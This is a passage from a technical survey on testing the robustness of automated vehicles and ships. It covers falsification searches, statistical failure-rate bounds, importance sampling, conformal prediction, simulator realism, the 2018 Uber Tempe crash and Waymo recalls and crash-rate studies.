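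Five of the systems had both a conventional controller and one trained by reinforcement learning. No search found a violation for either controller of a Toyota engine's fuel mixture. The table combines the runs for the other four systems. The middle columns show the share of random deviations that led to a violation. The last two show the smallest deviation that either search found to cause a violation, on a normalised scale where the largest deviations were about 0.7.

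| System | Violations, conventional | Violations, learned | Smallest deviation, conventional | Smallest deviation, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | 9% | 22% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Lunar lander | 24% | 33% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.3% | 18% | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Water tank | 36% | 30% | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Zhang and colleagues observe that the conventional controllers had larger safe regions and that their margins usually declined more smoothly. The cruise control results strongly support this, but the water tank results suggest the opposite. Because each system had only one pair of controllers, the differences may also reflect how well each controller was designed or trained. Zhang and colleagues call for further investigation and do not treat the comparison as a main result.

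CMA-ES generally found smaller violating deviations than random search, though often fewer of them, because it concentrated on the boundary between safe and unsafe parameters. It had no clear advantage with the conventional pole-balancing controller, where the margin stayed flat and then dropped abruptly, as in the ship example.

The size of a deviation also depends on how the tester measures it. If the cart becomes twice as heavy and the motor pushes twice as hard, both parameters have changed a lot, but the cart may accelerate almost as before. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the resulting behaviour instead of the parameters.

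### The most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure. At each step of the simulation, a search program chooses a disturbance, such as the error in the next radar reading. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for unlikely disturbances. In the simplest version, the disturbances are independent and the program maximises Σ log p(δₜ) over all sequences that end in failure, where p(δₜ) is the probability density of the disturbance at step t.

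Suppose two sequences of ten radar errors would each cause a collision. The first has one reading that is wrong by three standard deviations and nine that are exact. The second has ten readings that are all wrong by one standard deviation in the same direction. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, each reading lowers the log-likelihood of its sequence by half the square of its error in standard deviations. Ignoring a constant that both share, the first sequence scores −4.5 and the second −5, so the first is about 1.6 times as likely. A search that minimises the largest error would choose the second, less likely sequence.

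The answer changes if the radar's errors come mainly from a constant offset, because ten equal errors are then much more likely than one isolated large error. Like a perception error model, adaptive stress testing needs a realistic description of how errors persist.

Müller and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers steer the surrounding ships to create difficult encounters for an automated vessel. One of these studies, by Laursen and Mengshoel (2025), uses an evolutionary form of adaptive stress testing.

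### Found failures and empty searches

When a search finds a failure, it proves that the system can violate the formula in the simulator. Engineers can replay the case, look for the cause and test a correction. They can also build a monitor that warns when the parameters approach the unsafe region, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. If the simulator is inaccurate, the failure might not occur at sea.

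The share of scenarios in a search that end in failure doesn't measure how often a system will fail in use. In the ship experiment, the same baseline planner broke the rules in 4.3% of the random scenarios and 42.4% of those from the searches. Estimating the failure rate in use requires a test in which scenarios and errors occur as often as they do in reality.

A search that finds no failures does not prove that there are none. The Toyota fuel controller was the only system in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark whose deviations were sensor errors. The searches tested 600 deviations for each of its two controllers, and the researchers also checked a grid of 400 parameter combinations for each system. They conclude that the fuel controller is always robust within Toyota's parameter range. But a small unsafe region could lie between the tested points, and the inner search could have missed the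 worst behaviour at one of them.

Their results for adaptive cruise control illustrate the first problem. The conventional controller had unsafe parameters, but random search missed them in two of three runs. If one deviation in 300 causes a violation, as those runs suggest, a run of 100 random tests finds no violation 72% of the time. A guided search can do better, but its chance of success depends on how the margin varies across deviations and is usually unknown.

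Competitions help engineers choose a search tool. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest comparison of falsification tools on shared benchmark models. Such comparisons can show which tools find failures with the fewest simulations, but a tool that does well on the benchmarks may still miss failures in other systems.

### Gaussian processes and coverage

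Torben and colleagues designed their method to support a conclusion even when the search finds no failure. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the margin of each untested case from the results of similar tested cases. The model also gives each prediction a standard deviation, which is small near tested cases and large far from them. The method tests cases with a low predicted margin or a large standard deviation. It stops when it finds a violation or has covered the whole parameter range to a chosen level of confidence.

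A simple example has one parameter, the angle at which another vessel crosses the ship's path. Before any test, the model expects a margin of 200 m with a standard deviation of 100 m. A simulation at 90° then gives a margin of 150 m. For another angle x, a common version of the model calculates

c = exp( −(x − 90)² / 2ℓ² )

predicted margin = 200 + c(150 − 200)

standard deviation = 100√(1 − c²).

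The length scale ℓ determines how quickly the correlation c between two cases falls as they become less similar. With a length scale of 10°, the model predicts a margin of 156 ± 47 m at 95° and 193 ± 99 m at 110°. The probability of a violation is about 0.05% at 95° and 2.6% at 110°, so the next test should be at 110°, even though the predicted margin there is larger.

Torben and colleagues demonstrated their method on the collision avoidance system of a small high-speed vessel. They report that the method can verify the system in feasible time and that it found violations that would have been hard to detect manually or by brute force.

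The claim of coverage depends on the statistical model being right. If the length scale in the example is 2° instead of 10°, the probability of a violation at 95° is about fifty times as high, at 2.4%. The program can estimate the length scale from its simulations, but these may miss a sudden drop between two tested angles. Zhang and colleagues found such drops in several learned controllers, and a ship that turns at one angle and holds its course at the next could produce one too.

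High confidence in each case also does not guarantee high confidence in the whole range, just as a drone that is probably high enough at each moment may still sink too low at some point during a flight. And the confidence level covers only the quantities the program varied, so a search over crossing angles and speeds provides no evidence about lost radar echoes.

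## Estimating how often failures occur

A search for the worst case can show that an automated ship can fail, but not how often it will, because that also depends on how often dangerous conditions arise. Suppose the ship breaks a rule in one in 10 encounters in fog and one in 10,000 in clear weather. It would then break a rule about once in 480 encounters if 2% of them happen in fog, and about once in 100 if 10% do.

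To estimate a failure rate, the tester needs a distribution of conditions, meaning how often each kind of traffic, weather and sensor error occurs where the system will operate. The simplest method is to draw cases at random from this distribution and count the failures. The rate also needs a unit. One failure in 480 encounters means about one a month for a ship that meets 16 vessels a day, but less than one a year for a ship that meets one a day.

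### When no run fails

Let p be the probability that a single run fails. If the runs are independent, the probability that n runs in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester rules out every value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

At 95% confidence, the failure rate after n runs without a failure is below about 3/n. A claim of at most one failure in 10,000 runs needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. At 99% confidence the bound is 4.6/n, so the same claim needs about 46,000. If one of the n runs fails, the 95% bound rises to 4.7/n.

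The 95% means that a system that fails more often than claimed has less than a 5% chance of passing the test. But good systems often fail the test. A system that fails once in 20,000 runs, half as often as claimed, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would have to fail only about once in 285,000 runs.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. Repeating one simulated encounter 30,000 times with the same random errors gives no more information than running it once. If the tester makes ten near-copies of each of 3,000 encounters, the data support a bound closer to one in 1,000. If the developer changes the software after a failure, the earlier runs tested a different program and can't simply be counted toward the new version's bound.

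Evidence from before the test can reduce the number of test runs needed. Suppose that, based on proofs and component tests, engineers give a 90% probability to a failure rate of one in a million runs and a 10% probability to one in 10,000. After only 10,000 runs without a failure, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the worse rate to 4%. This result depends on the initial probabilities, which a reviewer may not accept.

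### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. If each mile counts as one run, driverless cars would have to drive 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than this. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

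The calculation assumes that no one dies during the test, that every mile carries the same independent risk and that the human death rate is known exactly. Kalra and Paddock point out that this rate is uncertain and changing. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and it includes motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the average. The mix of conditions also matters, because 275 million miles on dry suburban streets would not support a claim about all American roads.

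The table shows how the required distance changes with the question and with the type of event.

| To show with 95% confidence that the cars' rate is | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| no higher than the human rate, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| within 20% of an estimate, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
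| lower than the human rate, if it is 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The precision in the second row requires observing about 96 deaths. The mileage in the third row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be only 50%. If the cars were 5% safer instead of 20%, the test would take 215 billion miles.

Crash rates are much easier to measure than death rates, but a low crash rate does not prove a low death rate, because the rare fatal crashes may have different causes. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that it could be impossible to measure safety accurately until large numbers of driverless cars are on the road. The actual rates for today's fleets have to come from their operating records.

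### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Most runs in random testing are easy cases. If 2% of encounters happen in fog, 1,000 random encounters include about 20 in fog, and the system fails in about two of those. A tester could instead simulate 500 encounters in fog and 500 in clear weather, which would produce about 50 failures. The raw failure rate of 5% is far too high, but the tester can correct it by weighting each failure. Fog makes up 2% of real encounters and 50% of the test, so each failure in fog counts as 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 of a failure. The corrected estimate is 50 × 0.04/1,000 = 0.2%, or one in 500. This is close to the true rate of one in 480, which also includes rare failures in clear weather.

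This method is called importance sampling. Let r(x) be the probability density of condition x in reality and s(x) its density in the test. The estimate from N runs is

failure rate ≈ (1/N) Σ wᵢfᵢ, with wᵢ = r(xᵢ)/s(xᵢ),

where fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ cancels the change in how often each condition appears, so the estimate is correct on average. However, s(x) must be above zero wherever a failure can occur in reality.

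The savings can be very large for rare failures. Suppose another vessel would pass at 300 m, and the ship turns only if it estimates the passing distance to be below 500 m. The ship makes one estimate, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 50 m, so it fails to turn if the estimate is at least 200 m too high. An error that large is four standard deviations and has a probability of about one in 32,000. Random testing would take about 3.2 million runs to estimate this probability with a standard error of 10% of its value.

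The tester can instead draw errors from a bell curve centred on +200 m, so that about half the runs fail, and weight each failure by exp(8 − 0.08e), where e is the error in metres. A failure with an error of 200 m then counts as about 1/3,000 of a failure, and one with an error of 250 m as about 1/163,000. This method reaches the same precision in about 450 runs, a speed-up of about 7,000 times.

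The speed-up depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose an error of −200 m is just as dangerous, because the ship then turns too sharply and hits a third vessel. The true failure rate would be twice as high, but the shifted bell curve almost never produces such an error. The 450 runs would therefore give half the true rate, and the tester could not detect the mistake from their small standard error. An automated search for failures can find both dangerous regions first, so that the tester can sample from each.

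The estimate is also sensitive to the assumed distribution. If the standard deviation of the radar error is 60 m instead of 50 m, the ship fails to turn about once in 2,300 cases, 14 times as often. Running more simulations with the wrong standard deviation would not correct the estimate. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) applies adaptive sampling to perception error models, so its results depend on how well those models represent rare errors.

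### Distributions of margins

Because a failure rate doesn't measure how severe the failures are, Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues (2013), in *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models*, calculate the STL margin of many random runs and examine the whole distribution. In one example, a chemical system with two stable states must settle above a limit of 300 molecules, and does so in 46% of runs. The successful runs have an average margin of +170 and the others −240, so almost no run has a margin near the overall average of −53. A system that stays close to the limit could also succeed in 46% of runs, but its failures would be less severe.

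*Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) uses simulated runs to estimate an upper bound on the risk of having too little margin. It applies the method to four neural networks that keep a car in its lane in the CARLA simulator, and selects the least risky one for each of five specifications.

*RobTL* compares the behaviour of a system with and without a perturbation. It works as follows:

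1. Simulate the undisturbed system many times and record its state at each step.
2. Simulate it again with the perturbation, usually several times for each original run.
3. Give every state a penalty from 0 (as desired) to 1 (as bad as possible).
4. For each moment, sort the two lists of penalties from lowest to highest and compare them place by place.

If both lists contain N penalties, with a₁ to a_N for the sorted undisturbed runs and b₁ to b_N for the sorted disturbed runs, the distance is

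(1/N) Σ max(bᵢ − aᵢ, 0).

This is a one-sided form of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to match another. The one-sided form counts only changes for the worse.

Suppose a ship's penalty is 0 at a separation of 1,000 m and rises evenly to 1 at 0 m. In four undisturbed runs, the ship passes another vessel at 800 m each time, so every penalty is 0.2. With radar noise, it passes at 1,000, 1,000, 800 and 400 m, which gives penalties of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. The average separation is still 800 m, but the RobTL distance is 0.4/4 = 0.1 because of the one close pass. In the special case where the penalty is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the distance equals the rise in the failure rate, which is the share of runs in violation at that moment.

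Engineers can write rules that limit these distances over time. For example, a rule might allow radar noise to disturb the ship at first but require the distance to stay below 0.05 after two minutes. Because the program calculates the distance from a limited number of simulations, it estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It repeatedly samples the existing results with replacement and calculates how much the distance varies between samples. If the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.043 to 0.053, the verdict is "unknown" because the interval contains the 0.05 limit.

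In the worked example in *RobTL*, an attacker lowers the reading of an engine's temperature sensor by a random amount for 100 steps. This delays cooling and stresses the engine, and smaller temperature differences remain after the attack ends. Increasing the number of bootstrap samples from 50 to 100 left the confidence intervals about 0.008 wide. Bootstrapping only reuses existing runs, so narrower intervals require more simulations. *On The Road Again (Safely)* (Betancourt and Castiglioni, 2025) applies the same logic to a simulated highway and analyses how perturbations affect the safety of one controlled vehicle among others.

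### A prediction with a stated miss rate

During an encounter, a ship's control system may need to check whether the ship will keep its distance until the end. It can predict the rest of the encounter and calculate an STL margin, but the prediction may be wrong. Conformal prediction uses the errors in earlier predictions to calculate how much to reduce the margin to allow for this.

The tester begins with calibration runs, whose predictions and outcomes are both known, and scores each run by its worst prediction error. Suppose that in one run the program predicted separations of 900, 640, 540 and 610 m, and the true values were 840, 650, 520 and 600 m. The worst error is 60 m. An STL margin in metres changes by at most the largest error in the distances, so the true margin cannot be more than 60 m below the predicted one.

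With n calibration runs and an allowed miss rate α, the tester sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 runs and a miss rate of 5%, this is the 95th smallest score, since 100 × 0.95 = 95. If that score is 30 m and the ship's predicted margin is 40 m, the actual margin will be at least 10 m with 95% probability.

This works because the score of a new run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 old scores. It therefore has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest old score. The errors do not have to follow a bell curve, and the prediction program does not have to be accurate, although a poor program has larger scores.

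*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) also uses a more direct score, the predicted margin minus the true margin. In the example above, the predicted margin is 40 m and the true margin is 20 m, so the score is 20 m instead of 60 m. The large error in the first separation does not affect this score because the vessels were still far apart.

The 5% miss rate is an average over all encounters. If a tenth of them happen in fog, the rate could be 1% in clear weather and 41% in fog. Lower miss rates also require more calibration runs. A rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 runs, and with only that many, the tester must use the largest score.

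The guarantee no longer holds if conditions change after calibration. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve centred on zero and the 95th percentile is 30 m. If fog doubles all the errors, they exceed 30 m in about 21% of encounters. To handle such changes, the 2023 paper assumes a limit on how much the distribution can shift and subtracts a larger error. As a simple example, suppose the shift changes the probability of any event by at most three percentage points. The tester can keep the 5% miss rate by using the 98th smallest of the 99 scores. If the shift could be five points or more, no number of calibration runs would be enough. The tester also needs evidence for the assumed limit, which usually means collecting data in the new conditions.

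### Simulated and real failures

A failure rate from a simulation applies to real vehicles only if the simulator is realistic enough. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead. It can miss a failure that would occur in reality, which gives false confidence, or produce one that would not, which is a false alarm. Earlier research found that only some simulated failures transferred to physical vehicles, and that different simulators gave different results for the same driver assistance system.

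Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Although 94% report some measurement or validation, only 61 use measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study might therefore show that its simulated images look realistic without showing that the car fails in the same situations in both kinds of test.

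Few experiments run matched tests in simulation and reality. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did so with a small model car on two indoor tracks. They tested two driving systems, one that maps camera images directly to driving commands and one with separate perception and planning programs. Each had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles in four set-ups:

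- a fully simulated car
- the physical car with simulated sensor data
- the physical car with simulated objects inserted into its real sensor data
- the physical car with real obstacles and sensor data

The researchers ran hundreds of tests with matched roads and obstacles. Full simulation underestimated the variability of real driving because its physics were too idealized. Using the physical car made the motion more realistic but did not correct the sensor data. Inserting simulated objects into real sensor data came closest to reality and was the only partly simulated method that reproduced the real failures. Differences in perception changed the car's behaviour more than differences in motion did. These results support testing with real sensor data, but indoor tests of a model car cannot establish how well a simulator predicts failures of a full-size car in rain or fog. All the driving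 software ran on a workstation, so the experiment did not test delays in an onboard computer.

Underestimating variability can make the estimated failure rate far too low. Suppose a ship's margin averages 100 m and follows a bell curve. If the simulated standard deviation is 20 m, the ship breaks the rule about once in 3.5 million encounters. If the real standard deviation is 35 m, the ship breaks it about once in 470 encounters. The simulator has the correct average but underestimates the failure rate by a factor of more than 7,000.

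How realistic a simulator must be depends on the test. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that engineers at several companies said a simulator can be good enough for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing. They found lighting, shadows and reflections, among other effects, hard to reproduce. A simulated failure rate is therefore more credible if it depends mainly on how a planner reacts to known positions than if it depends on simulated glare.

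Matching failure rates are not enough to validate a simulator. Suppose a car fails in 10 of 100 scenarios both in simulation and on a test track, but only four of those scenarios are the same. The rates match, but the simulator has produced six false alarms and missed six real failures. With a different mix of scenarios, the rates could differ. *Sim2Sea* (2026) addresses a related problem, transferring a ship navigation policy from simulation to real vessels. Even if a policy worked well at sea, that would not show that the simulator predicts how often the policy fails.

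Track and sea tests are usually too few to check a rare failure rate directly. If a simulator predicts one failure in 1,000 encounters and 100 real encounters pass without one, the real rate could still be as high as 3%. But engineers can also compare the safety margins in simulated and real encounters. With 100 of each, they can easily detect a difference as large as that between standard deviations of 20 m and 35 m, even if no run fails.

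## What operating records show

Operating records come from vehicles in real traffic, so they include errors and situations that nobody thought to simulate. An accident investigation can trace how one wrong decision came about, and fleet statistics can show how often vehicles crash. But operating records don't allow controlled comparisons, because nobody can repeat a drive with only one condition changed, such as the presence of fog.

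### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, shortly before 10 p.m., a test car running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the system reported no sensor fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the system's decisions from the car's data.

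The system classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It predicted the object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class. For example, it usually predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the past positions. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other", so it predicted that the object would stay where it was.

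| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
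| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the system was left with a single position, from which it could not infer movement. A stable label would not have been enough either. When the label stayed the same for a moment, the system predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel along the left lane, the usual goal for its class. The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

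At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required braking beyond the system's limits of 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for the rate at which deceleration could increase. In such an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the system still could not prevent the collision within its limits, and it was designed not to apply emergency braking in that case. It sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

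The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how the late prediction affected the crash. Within its braking limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop, and it was about 50 m from the woman when the system first classified her as a bicycle. It could still have stopped if it had started braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. The system detected the danger one second later, with 22 m left. Immediate braking within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph.

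After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay and let the braking build up four times as fast. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation is evidence that the changes fix this case, but Uber knew the details of the crash when it made them.

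### Causes outside the software

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She had looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds. The board also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It also cited the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

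Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic.

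Uber's earlier record gave little warning. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents over about 18 months of automated driving. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car did not hit a pedestrian in any. The fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Even if the software never changed, 50,000 trips without a fatal crash show only that the fatal crash rate is below about one in 17,000 trips, by the zero-failure bound. Operators told the investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, so their interventions may have hidden how poorly the system handled jaywalkers.

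### Recalls for wrong decisions

Recall files describe dangerous decisions whether or not they led to a crash. On 20 April 2026, an empty car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, encountered an impassable flooded stretch of road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, published the company's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car slowed and drove into the water, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). According to recall documents quoted in that article, on faster roads the car may slow but not stop after it detects a lane that might be too flooded to cross.

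NHTSA (2026) put the number of potentially affected systems at 3,791 in its letter acknowledging the recall. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent software fix, which was still unfinished on 12 May, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

The wording of the recall suggests that the problem lay more in how the car responded to the water than in whether it detected it. Slowing down is often sensible under uncertainty, as for a ship in fog, but a slow car can still get stuck or float in deep water. A specification therefore has to state which cautious action suits each kind of uncertainty. A flip rate would also be misleading here, because the water did change the car's decision, but not by enough.

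In June 2026, Waymo recalled another 3,871 systems because the software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed (NHTSA, 2026). *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the recall entry, lists the remedy as a software update from 16 June that lets cars detect and avoid such zones.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier defect in which Waymo cars correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights but sometimes drove off while the lights were still flashing. All the affected cars had already received new software when Waymo filed the report in December 2025.

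The figures of 3,791 and 3,871 are counts of systems that run the faulty software, not of wrong decisions. Cars that run the same software share its weaknesses, so this is a common mode failure across a fleet. An update can reach every car at once, whether it corrects a fault or introduces one.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that NHTSA requires operators to file, and the data on human drivers come from state police databases.

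Operators had to report even trivial contacts, whereas human drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police. The three researchers therefore read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, and still only 22% of the 736 incidents qualified. The 736 included incidents from other operators and from supervised driving.

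Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The table shows Waymo's rate divided by the human rate.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
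| From the side or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Waymo car hit another from behind | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another car hit the Waymo car from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a bicyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall difference is too large to be chance, but the bicycle crash rate could be anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high. No Waymo crash in the sample was fatal, but at the human rate only about 1.1 fatal crashes would be expected in 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have no fatal crashes over that distance about a third of the time.

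The injury figure partly reflects the fact that nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated that occupancy explains about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash causes injuries. That estimate covers several operators and compares the share of crashes that cause injuries, not the number of crashes per mile.

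### The choice of human benchmark

The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found that the reduction was largest for crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's latest count, through June 2026, covers 271.3 million driverless miles. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than its human benchmark and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

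These percentages depend on the benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo compares its cars with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds crashes not reported to the police and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues do not add unreported crashes, and they include Oakland and other surrounding areas. The benchmarks also cover different periods. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark by Waymo's calculation and 76% fewer by Teoh and colleagues', although the second figure is based on only five Waymo crashes.

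The 95% reduction in serious crashes corresponds to about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. A count of three has a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be from 85% to 99%, before allowing for errors in the benchmark. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and lists the case as "unknown" if it cannot obtain one in time. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation requires a record without deaths, and Waymo's serious-crash category combines deaths with serious injuries.

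### Rain, glare and needless braking

Two of the 64 Waymo crashes (3%) happened on wet roads, compared with 5% of the human crashes. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage for wet roads, so they could not calculate a crash rate for them. If 3% of Waymo's miles were on wet roads, the cars crashed at the same rate on wet and dry roads. If the share was 0.5%, or 250,000 miles, they crashed eight times per million miles on wet roads, more than six times their rate on dry ones. If it was 6%, they crashed about half as often per mile on wet roads as on dry ones. The overall rate is 1.28 crashes per million miles in all three cases.

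Even if the mileage were known, two crashes would be too few to support a conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for a count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, a factor of 30. Missing mileage also limits the comparison for darkness. 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones, but Waymo's cars may have driven more at night. The comparison has no category for glare or a faulty sensor.

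Operators also avoid difficult conditions. Uber did not test in heavy rain or snow, and Waymo responded to the flooded road by tightening its weather limits. This is a reasonable safety measure, but a fleet that stops driving whenever heavy rain begins can lower its crash rate without improving how its software handles rain.

Some robustness failures may appear in the records as another driver's mistake. For example, an automated car might brake hard because a reflection looks like an obstacle for a few frames. If the car behind hits it, the automated car is recorded as the struck vehicle. Teoh and colleagues found lower rates of some crash types for Waymo than for human drivers. Among those types, the difference was smallest for crashes in which the Waymo car was struck from behind, and the interval includes no difference.

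Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them, while the two numbers were equal for human drivers. Jang notes that this ratio would make automated cars look safer than they are if their abrupt braking caused others to hit them. As a check, Jang found that automated cars were already stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars, and took this as showing no sign of the problem. However, a car hit while braking is still moving, so the check cannot rule out abrupt braking as a cause. Investigators would need the car's sensor data to find out why it braked.

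### What operators disclose

Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 possibly reportable driverless crashes for Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, but without the mileage nobody can tell whether that is many or few. Jang compares the mix of crash types instead of rates, and so can include every operator. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. A smaller share does not necessarily mean a lower rate, because a large number of other crashes also reduces the share.

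The operators also write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify these texts and compared the results with other fields in the same reports. The descriptions often omitted facts relevant to severity:

- Of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the model rated 20 as too minor to report to the police because the text never mentioned the airbag.
- Of 241 crashes with an injury, it did the same for 18.
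- Of 26 crashes in which the damage showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, it recognised only seven.

Jang attributes the last result to how operators framed events. The study is a single-author preprint, and a language model's errors may not match those of human readers. Teoh and colleagues were partly protected from the effects of framing because they counted every crash with a recorded airbag deployment as reportable, regardless of the text.

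Omissions can distort a crash record more than wording does. Teoh and colleagues cite a crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. NHTSA later reached a consent order with Cruise because the company had not fully reported the crash.

Crash rates are hard to compare over time. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting, so a drop in reported crashes after that date may only mean operators no longer report the smallest ones. The software also changes, as the recalls show, so a crash rate for 2021 to 2024 is an average that includes versions no longer in use. Teoh and colleagues want operators to report mileage by month and place. Researchers could then combine it with weather records to estimate how far the cars drove in rain, though they would still not know when a car faced glare or had a dirty lens.

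### Records from ships

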